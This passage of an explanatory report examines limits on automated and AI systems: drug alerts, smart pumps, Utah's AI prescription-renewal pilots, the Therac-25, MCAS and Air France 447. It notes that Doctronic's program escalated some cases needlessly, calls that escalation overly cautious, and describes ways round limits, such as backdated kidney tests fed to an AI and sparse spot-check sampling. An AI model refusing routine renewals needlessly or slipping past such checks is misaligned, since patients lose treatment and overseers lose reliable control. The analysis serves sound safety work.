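| Bypasses that are justified | Wrong orders prevented | Right orders delayed | Hard stop is better if a wrong order does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 0 | any harm at all |
| 60% | 32 | 48 | over 1.5 times the harm of a delay |
| 80% | 16 | 64 | over 4 times |
| 95% | 4 | 76 | over 19 times |

The first row fits an order such as isotretinoin in pregnancy. In the last row, a hard stop makes sense only if the error would be catastrophic or staff can lift the stop so quickly that the delay does almost no harm. The calculation assumes that the hard stop catches every wrong order, but the Philadelphia hard stop missed some.

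### Dose limits in infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers whatever rate someone enters, and one wrong entry can be deadly. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2003) describes an order for nitroglycerin, a heart drug, in micrograms per minute. Someone programmed the pump in micrograms per kilogram per minute instead, and the patient received 60 times the intended dose.

"Smart" pumps check the drug and dose a nurse enters against a *drug library*, the hospital's list of drugs with their standard concentrations and dose limits. According to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026), the nurse can confirm a dose beyond a soft limit and continue, but at a hard limit she must either reprogram the infusion or stop using the safety software. She can therefore bypass even a hard limit by running the infusion outside the library, where the pump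 has no drug-specific limit to enforce.

In *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety*, Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues (2005) tested these pumps in critically ill patients. They switched the safety software off for eight weeks, on for eight, and then repeated the cycle. Across 744 admissions they found 219 medication errors. Of these, 25 caused preventable injuries, and another 155 reached the patient and could have caused harm. The most common errors were wrong infusion rates, and wrong doses of drugs that nurses adjust during treatment.

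Serious errors were no less frequent with the software on. Nurses often bypassed the drug library or continued past its warnings. They had little experience with the complicated pump, and its alarms were so frequent that nurses stopped taking them seriously. The trial is good evidence that easily avoided limits may achieve little, but much weaker evidence about limits that staff cannot avoid.

Better compliance would still not prevent most injuries from intravenous drugs. A dose can be within a pump's limits but wrong for the patient. Researchers examined the records of 4,604 intensive care patients at two other hospitals, from before and after the hospitals replaced ordinary pumps with smart ones. They identified 100 preventable injuries from intravenous drugs, and only four involved the kind of error smart pumps were designed to catch.

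Some hospitals now link pumps to the electronic record. The nurse scans barcodes and the order programs the pump, so she no longer has to choose between the library and the manual route. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* (2020) says such links can prevent errors that a dose limit would miss, such as giving a drug to the wrong patient. It cites a finding that they cut reported programming incidents by a ratio of three to one, though the true reduction could be larger or smaller because staff chose which incidents to report. If a doctor orders the wrong drug, the link will still program the pump to deliver it.

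Installing the link does not ensure that nurses use it. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023) say in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* that American hospitals have implemented the technology poorly. The health system they describe produced automated reports on how often staff used the link and assigned one nurse to follow up on them.

### What hospitals have tried

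Hospitals have tried to keep doctors from ignoring warnings by showing fewer of them, either removing alerts for minor interactions or making an alert depend on the patient's laboratory results. O'Sullivan and colleagues found 18 studies of ways to reduce alert fatigue, but only five of the 44 studies in their review measured patient outcomes. Allergy alerts are promising candidates for removal because most bypasses of them are justified. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses past records that a patient tolerated a drug to find alerts that were probably false. Testing whether doctors then pay more attention to the remaining alerts would require a separate trial.

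Another approach is to match the strength of the stop to the danger. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports results from a hospital with three levels:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The levels covered different problems, so the strength of the stop does not explain the whole difference. But if 99% of reminders change nothing, the hospital could probably drop most of them. The study recommends mandatory stops for contraindicated drugs, which a patient should not have at all, and warnings for doubtful doses. It did not determine how many of the stopped prescriptions were right for the patient.

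Software can also learn which alerts each doctor ignores and stop showing them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) says that this approach, like tiered alerts and required justifications, has proved feasible only in single-site studies. It would also hide warnings that a doctor should heed if she habitually ignores them.

Making doctors respond to a soft stop may not help either. A separate trial, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), tested an alert about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians had to respond before continuing, but the alert worked no better than a commercial one that needed no response.

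The Philadelphia experience suggests that a fast exception route may not do enough to reduce the harm of a hard stop. Clinicians used the on-screen exception for only seven alerts. It covered preventive use of the antibiotic against one type of pneumonia, yet one of the four affected patients missed preventive treatment with that same drug. An exception may fail if a hurried doctor does not notice it or realise that it applies. Monitoring achieved more, since the monthly checks found the delays and led the board to remove the stop, but only after four patients had gone without treatment they needed.

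### Limits on staff and limits on an AI

All these systems restrain people. A hard stop on an AI should usually do less harm than the same stop on a doctor. In Philadelphia, the software blocked the person best placed to judge whether the patient was an exception. If a hospital forbids an AI to order warfarin with this antibiotic, a doctor can still order both. The hospital can therefore set stricter limits for the AI than for its staff, as long as a doctor is within reach. If a patient has only the AI, nobody can make an exception, and the delay could last much longer than three days.

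A poorly chosen limit on an AI can weaken the approval step behind it. The bypass rates do not apply to the AI itself, because software does not develop alert fatigue and cannot bypass a limit it has no technical means of passing. But the person who reviews the blocked cases may respond to them much as doctors respond to drug alerts. If the AI refers 50 renewals a day because of minor interactions and 48 turn out to be harmless, the reviewer will probably start approving them by habit.

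Staff may also get around an AI's limits by changing the data it receives. Suppose a program refuses to renew prescriptions for patients who have no recent kidney test, and a busy clinic finds that entering last year's result with today's date gets the request through. The program could then renew a drug that the patient's kidneys can no longer clear, even though it applied its limit correctly.

Unlike a pop-up, an AI can send each blocked case straight to a named clinician and record how long the patient waits. Developers would have to count those waits as carefully as the dangerous orders the AI prevents. The Philadelphia trial would have looked like a clear success if the researchers had counted only reorders.

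## Can authority be widened in stages? Utah's prescribing pilots

The dose limits in a drug pump stay the same until a hospital changes them. Staged authority loosens a system's limits as evidence accumulates, so its safety depends on how much evidence each step requires. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the state's pilot with Doctronic in January 2026 as the first state-approved program of its kind in the country. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement is titled a draft, but officials and the company signed it in October 2025.

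### What Doctronic's program may do

The program may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it may renew only the 192 drugs listed in an attachment to the agreement. Patients get a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician in person or by telehealth. The limit depends on the standard of care for each drug, and the agreement does not specify it.

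The list runs from vitamins and allergy sprays to blood thinners, eleven antidepressants and two older diabetes drugs that can push glucose too low. It includes a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, although the state says the pilot excludes addictive substances. The list also includes two dementia drugs, donepezil and memantine. The program relies heavily on patients' own reports of their health, and people with dementia may not be able to report it accurately.

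Before it renews anything, the program goes through these checks:

1. Identity. An outside company confirms who the patient is, to a federal standard for remote identity checks.
2. Prescription. The patient photographs an old label or bottle, and the software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. Pharmacy data. The program searches Surescripts for a more recent prescription.
4. Medical questions. It asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and any laboratory tests that are due.

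If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. If the program cannot read the label or match the name, the patient gets a message that it cannot help and an email address for technical support, which is a poor fallback for someone about to run out of tablets.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The program must escalate a case that is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug is causing complications.

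In the later phases, a renewal may carry the name of a doctor who never reviewed it. The state has agreed not to discipline clinicians working for Doctronic merely for being the named prescriber, provided they have no direct contact with the patient, though patients keep their right to sue. This protects doctors from professional blame for decisions they did not make. But the name on the prescription no longer shows who made the decision, and showing that was one of the main arguments for requiring a signature.

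### Three phases

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Benchmarks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Approval rate, agreement with doctors, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, speed |

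In phase two, the doctor's review changes from approval to monitoring, because the patient may have collected the tablets before it happens. The agreement sets no deadline for the review. A review two days later can still stop the patient from taking most of a 90-day supply, but it may come too late for a patient who has just started another drug that interacts with the prescribed one.

The agreement lists benchmarks but sets no values for them, so it is unclear how often the program must agree with doctors to move to phase two, or how low that rate would have to be to end the pilot. It is also unclear whether a higher approval rate is better, since a program that approved every request would have the highest rate.

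Some press accounts of the phases differ from the agreement. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement gives 250 patients in total, as does *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that doctors will check a 10% sample in phase two, but the agreement requires them to review every case in that phase.

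The list has nine drug classes, so reviewing 250 prescriptions per class would mean 2,250 reviews. Under the signed terms, doctors review 250 patients in total across 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug if each patient renews one. Some drugs would almost certainly enter phase two without any reviewed renewals.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

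Doctors judged 69% of the program's escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. According to the state's data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), patients whose cases were escalated got a telehealth appointment with a human clinician.

For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Program recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
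| Program recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Program recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Program escalated, doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| Program escalated, doctor thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure makes the program look better than it should, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about. The second review could therefore turn disagreements into agreements, but not agreements into disagreements. The 91% figure is fairer. In phase three, the 22 renewals that satisfied neither doctor would go straight to the pharmacy, and a 10% sample checked afterwards would include about two of them.

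A doctor may want another blood test without considering a renewal dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes a status report published about three months into the pilot. By then, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors on a published scale of medical risk, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate".

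Most of this evidence comes from Doctronic, which wants the pilot to advance. The reviewing doctors worked for the company, though the state has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give the number of cases, so the percentages are hard to interpret. For example, if the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95%.

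An outside security test also found that the program is potentially vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevent the program from supplying controlled drugs. Results from ordinary patients are a weak test of that conclusion, because a small pilot may include nobody who lies to get a drug.

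### Agreement is not a patient outcome

The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the program had gathered. Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner rivaroxaban does not mention that her stools have turned black, a sign of bleeding in the gut. The program and the doctor may both approve the renewal, and the pilot would record an agreement. If a doctor insisted on a blood test for a patient who would have come to no harm without one, the pilot would record a disagreement.

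An agreement rate also does not measure whether patients took their tablets or became healthier. Utah said in its status report that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because most outcome measures come in later phases. It had heard anecdotal reports of round-the-clock service, support in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm from a renewal that it learns of. But a patient who bleeds will probably go to a hospital, where the staff may not know that an AI renewed the drug. Doctronic also does not alert the original prescriber, so that doctor may not link the bleeding to the renewal. The lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that nobody was harmed, and in phase one a doctor had approved every renewal anyway.

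To measure serious harm, researchers would need to follow patients through hospital and pharmacy records and compare them with people who renewed in the ordinary way. If serious harm followed 2 in 1,000 ordinary renewals and 3 in 1,000 AI renewals, the invented rates used earlier, a trial would need about 39,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial measuring more common outcomes, such as days without medicine or changes in blood pressure, would need far fewer patients and could show whether faster renewals help.

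### What 250 reviewed cases can rule out

Suppose doctors review $n$ independent cases and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above the limit, the chance of a clean record would be less than one in twenty.

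| Cases reviewed, no serious error | Upper 95% limit | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Finding no serious errors in phase one would therefore still be compatible with a serious error rate of 1.2%, or about 12 of the 1,000 patients in phase two. Finding none in either phase would lower that limit to 0.24%. The true rate could be far lower, but the pilot could not show that.

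Small samples expose common faults much better than rare ones. If one renewal in 20 were seriously wrong, doctors reviewing 250 cases would almost certainly find the problem, even if they noticed only half of the errors. The best argument for staging is that a small first stage can stop a bad system before it reaches many patients.

The limits for Doctronic would be looser than the table suggests. If phase one covered 250 requests with no serious errors, and the program recommended renewal in 72% of them, doctors would have checked only 180 recommended renewals, and the upper limit on the serious error rate would be 1.7%. The evidence for particular drugs would be weaker still. If ten of the patients took a blood thinner and none had a serious error, the true rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%.

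The cases may not be independent either. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If a patient has forgotten to mention kidney disease, all three renewals rely on the same incomplete record, so they are not three separate tests.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If their catch rate is $c$, a clean record rules out only rates above about

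$$\frac{3}{cn}$$

With a catch rate of 50%, the limit is 2.4% after 250 cases and 0.48% after 1,250. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that 50% is plausible for errors of judgement. Utah could measure the actual rate by inserting known errors, as in the trial outlined earlier.

Finally, a record of past cases is evidence about the version of the program that handled them. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests now that doctors have found some escalations overly cautious. Tuning could spare many of the 87 patients in 1,000 who were referred needlessly an unnecessary referral, but it could also lead the program to approve requests from some of the 193 it was right to refer. After such a change, the earlier cases would be weaker evidence, and the state would have good reason to repeat some of the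 phase-one review. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool faced at the start.

### Spot checks in the last phase

In phase three, doctors would review only 5–10% of renewals each month. Suppose the program makes 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them are seriously wrong. A random 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample would have a 65% chance. If reviewers noticed only half of the errors in their sample, the chances of catching at least one would fall to 22% and 40%.

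If reviewers sampled a fraction $s$ of cases and caught a fraction $c$ of the errors in them, an average of $1/(sc)$ errors would occur by the time they found the first one. With 5% sampling and half of errors caught, that is 40 errors. Reviewers could therefore use the sampling planned for phase three to estimate the rate of a common error over time, but it would be a slow way to discover a new and rare fault.

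The same reviewers could find more errors by checking every blood-thinner renewal and very few vitamin renewals. The agreement does require a separate quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but the program has already flagged those as difficult. The more dangerous errors are probably among the renewals it did not escalate.

### The dispute over suspending the pilot

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the program went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians later wrote to the board with similar concerns.

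The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Officials added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting and reminded it that its role was advisory.

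The state's main answer to the board's objection applies only to phase one. In phase two, renewals will go out before a doctor sees them, so the objection will need a different answer. Officials partly provided one by saying that Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety in phase one, but the signed plan defines the phases only by the number of patients.

The pilot continued. In May, state officials considered making it conditional on access to patients' health records, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The state also started the independent review and formed a joint working group with the board. The board gained some influence. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who heads the office, said that board members had helped develop one of the pilots that followed in October.

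In its reply to the board, the state said it could modify or cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met". Either side may also end the agreement at any time for any reason, so the state does not have to prove a breach or wait for an injury. But without published values for the benchmarks, outsiders cannot tell when the state should modify or cancel the pilot.

Ending the agreement would in effect pause the whole program, which raises the same question about the fallback state. Doctronic would lose its legal protection for renewals by AI, but the termination clause does not provide for patients whose tablets are about to run out. Those with no other doctor would have the most trouble getting renewals elsewhere.

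The agreement lasts 12 months from signing, until late October 2026, and can be extended once by up to a year. About seven months after launch, the program was still in phase one, with roughly three months of the original term left for the other two phases. Most measures of benefit belong to those two phases, so the state was unlikely to learn much about benefits without an extension.

### The October 2026 pilots

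On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, along with agreements that let the health systems Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health test AI tools. KPCW reports that outside evaluators will help oversee the expanded program.

August AI's pilot is the most similar to Doctronic's. According to Holland & Knight, it covers refills of non-controlled drugs for stable adults, and doctors or other prescribers will at first review refills before they are issued, then only afterwards in later phases. The system also screens patients for suicidality. Doctronic's agreement does not list this check, which a patient on one of the eleven antidepressants could need, but Doctronic's questions about symptoms might cover it.

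Expect Fitness will use AI to plan physical therapy for women with pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth. Its software assigns a diagnosis based on a questionnaire and drafts home exercises. Licensed physical therapists review the plans in the first phase. A wrong exercise plan will usually do less harm than a wrong drug, but a wrong diagnosis could delay treatment for something more serious.

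Unlike Doctronic's program, Nolla Health's pilot lets AI diagnose acne and start a treatment. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* explains that patients answer a questionnaire and upload photographs of their face, which the system uses to score the severity of the acne and choose a treatment. Nolla's limits on patients and drugs are much tighter than Doctronic's. Only adults with mild to moderate acne qualify, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions.

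| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew a prescription | Diagnose acne and start treatment |
| Drugs | 192 | Eight creams and gels |
| Doctors review before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals a month | At least 10% of prescriptions a month |

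The figures for Nolla's drugs and phases come from Entrepreneur's *Utah’s Breakout Star Is an AI App That Writes Acne Prescriptions*, although the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second phase would cover about 500 patients. If there were no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be 3% after the first 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Those limits are looser than Doctronic's, but it is reasonable to require fewer cases when the worst likely harm is smaller, and an error with an acne cream is much less likely to kill someone than an error with a blood thinner.

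Nolla's pilot also collects better information in some ways. Patients have weekly check-ins, so the company should learn whether their skin improves or the cream irritates it. The company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. Cybernews reports that two doctors will review every prescription in the first phase. If the doctors work independently, the rate at which they disagree with each other would provide a baseline for judging how often the AI disagrees with them.

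Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's output. It also provides for outside auditors, vetted by the state, to receive data for statistical validation. The 12-month trial starts when the service becomes available to customers, so preparation time does not count toward it.

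Nolla says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. If a state set a numerical threshold for moving to the next phase, such as 95% agreement, outsiders could at least check whether a company had met it. But a test of 100 cases would be imprecise. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would have an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100, while one with a true rate of exactly 95% would have a 38% chance of falling short. A threshold based on agreement alone would also count a disagreement about which cream to use the same as a failure to notice a pregnancy, so the state would need to set a separate limit for serious errors.

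Fadul told KSL that he hopes the service will eventually treat patients as young as 13, and that Nolla is exploring birth control. A good record with acne creams would be weak evidence that the service could safely prescribe birth control pills. Some of these pills raise the risk of blood clots, and whether they are safe for a patient depends on factors such as blood pressure, smoking and a history of migraine, which a photograph of the face cannot show.

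## Do limits and handovers hold over time? Radiotherapy and aviation

Utah's agreements specify when an AI's authority may widen. Authority can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it, as when engineers drop an old safeguard from a new model or strengthen a function after its safety assessment. Handovers can get worse too, because people who seldom take over get out of practice. Such problems may take years to appear. AI prescribing is too new to have produced much evidence about them, but investigators have documented them in detail for older machines.

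### How the Therac-25 lost its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) put on the market in late 1982. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and government records to reconstruct how this happened.

The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

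The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently ignored software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

The Therac-25 also reused software from older machines, including a fault that their hardware had hidden. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that his Therac-20, one of the older machines, blew fuses whenever a new class of students used it. The students' unusual edits to the settings triggered the fault, but protective circuits kept the beam off. The same fault killed patients on the Therac-25. This is unusually direct evidence for making hard stops independent of the software they guard against.

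At the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, the fault appeared only when an operator corrected a setting quickly. She had typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, changed it to "e" for electron, and pressed the return key several times to confirm the other settings. The software missed part of the correction. By then the center had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. Even if those cases were independent, they would rule out only a serious error rate above about 0.6%. They were weaker evidence than that, because operators type faster with experience and fast typing triggered the fault.

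AECL had weakened another safeguard because users found it slow. Operators originally set some treatment values by hand in the treatment room and then typed them at the console, so that the computer could compare the two. AECL later let them copy the values by pressing return instead. A copied value always matches, so the comparison could no longer catch a mistake in the values set by hand.

### Pauses that taught operators to continue

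The Therac-25 could stop in two ways. A "suspend" required a complete reset. After a "pause", the operator could resume by pressing one key, P, and could do this up to five times before the machine needed a reset.

Most pauses were harmless. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The screen might show only "Malfunction 54", and the operator's manual did not explain the codes. One operator testified that her training had led her to think an overdose was virtually impossible. Pressing P usually continued the treatment without harm, while calling a technician made patients wait and might well turn up nothing wrong.

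Suppose, for illustration, that a machine pauses 20 times a day for 250 days, and one of those 5,000 pauses is dangerous. Pressing P to continue would then be the right choice 99.98% of the time. Blaming the operator is a mistake because she had good reason to continue and could not tell from the screen that this pause was different.

In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 radiotherapy machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator kept pressing P to proceed until the machine suspended treatment after the fifth pause. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single dose. In Tyler, Texas, the following March, the console showed that a patient had received 6 of the 202 units ordered. The operator pressed P just as the patient was getting up to find help. She could not see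 or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later.

After the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators told AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment. AECL instead cut the number of retries allowed from five to three. The lower limit could not have helped the patient in Tyler, whose operator pressed the proceed key only once.

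A stricter pause would not have saved every patient. When a second patient in Tyler received an overdose three weeks later, the operator heard him moaning and went straight in, but the patient still died. The machine delivered these overdoses in less than a second, before it paused, so only a check that kept the beam off could have protected him.

AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added hardware safeguards. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups on machines that still have them.

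### More authority than the assessment assumed

The Therac-25 had a coding error, which Leveson and Turner consider unusual. In most computer-related accidents, the software does what its designers specified and the specification is wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing added it so that the MAX would feel the same to fly as earlier 737s, according to Fortune (2020).

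Boeing increased the authority of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could automatically push the nose down, during development, beyond what the safety assessment had assumed. It could activate repeatedly based on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 that sensor failed on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off. The same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

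The pilots were supposed to be the safeguard if MCAS acted wrongly. Federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds, Courthouse News reports. But in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". CBS News reports that Boeing noted this in six internal documents but never told its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and that the rules did not require it to. In 2016, Boeing employees also questioned MCAS's repeated activations and its reliance on one sensor.

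Airline pilots were even less likely to respond in time because many did not know that MCAS existed. The House committee accused Boeing of concealing the system from them, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). The FAA later required MCAS to use two sensors, so the software can at least detect when they disagree.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsh on Boeing and the FAA. Both have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations allowed Boeing to increase a function's authority while relying on an assumption about pilots that its own test contradicted.

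### Small changes add up

Drift is hard to notice when each change looks reasonable. Suppose a clinic lets an AI renew a prescription once, for 30 days, before a doctor sees the patient. A year later, the pharmacy team extends each renewal to 90 days to save patients a trip. Another team then allows three renewals in a row. Each change triples the time a patient can go without seeing a doctor, so together they raise it from 30 days to 270. The clinic may have originally judged a missed kidney problem tolerable because a doctor would find it within a month, which is no longer true.

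The clinic could guard against this by writing down the assumptions behind each limit as well as the limit itself. If a limit assumes that a doctor will see the patient within 30 days, a later team can check whether that will still be true before it changes the software. If it won't be, someone has to repeat the assessment. AECL might have caught its mistake by checking whether the old software depended on the old interlocks.

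A limit can also become less protective even if the software stays the same. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026) point out that software for planning radiotherapy often learns the preferences of the hospital that supplied its training data, so it may perform worse as equipment and treatment practices change. A hospital that reassesses its AI only after software updates would miss this decline, so it also needs reviews at fixed intervals.

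### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to do when speed readings conflict, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night in turbulence. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier. All 228 people on board died.

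France's accident investigation bureau, BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012:

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | A co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 1 minute | All three displayed speeds agree |
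| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns and the stall warning stops |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault lasted only about a minute. In that time, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and began to stall, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. He needed to lower the nose to recover, but he mostly kept pulling it up. BEA attributes his first abrupt movements to surprise and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

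The crew took control almost at once. The handover would have passed a test that measured only response time, which is mostly what the time budget for approvals measures. But the crew did not understand the problem. The aircraft's monitoring had reacted to this kind of fault, but no message on the screen showed that the speed readings were unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have led the pilot to fear that he was flying too fast.

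The alarms made matters worse. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The stall warning later stopped because the stall was so severe that the computer treated the speed readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action appeared to bring the stall back. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) reports BEA's conclusion that the crew probably never understood that it faced a "simple" loss of speed information.

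Calling the captain did not help either. Alarms were sounding when he walked into the cockpit, and his colleagues told him they had lost control and tried everything. He had not seen how the problem began and had no time to find out. A senior doctor could be in a similar position if an AI-controlled infusion stopped and the nurse could not say what it had been doing for the past ten minutes.

An unusually weak crew is a poor explanation for all this, since the captain had nearly 11,000 flying hours and one of the co-pilots had more than 6,500. In the earlier incidents that BEA studied, almost all the crews that heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. The Air France pilots had practised for unreliable speed readings a few months before, but that exercise did not include the stream of fault messages they saw on the night. The safety model also relied on pilots recognising a stall years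 after their basic training, although most would rarely come near one. Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983, and it remains a concern. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a recent warning that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes in small aircraft.

The fallback may have been part of the problem. The Airbus returned control to its pilots when they had the least information, whereas an insulin pump's preset rate gives the user time to work out why the sensor failed. A fallback that held the nose and engine power steady for a minute might have kept the plane flying until the fault cleared, though it would have had its own risks in turbulence.

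### A system that waits until the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. To prevent them, the Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It works under narrow rules:

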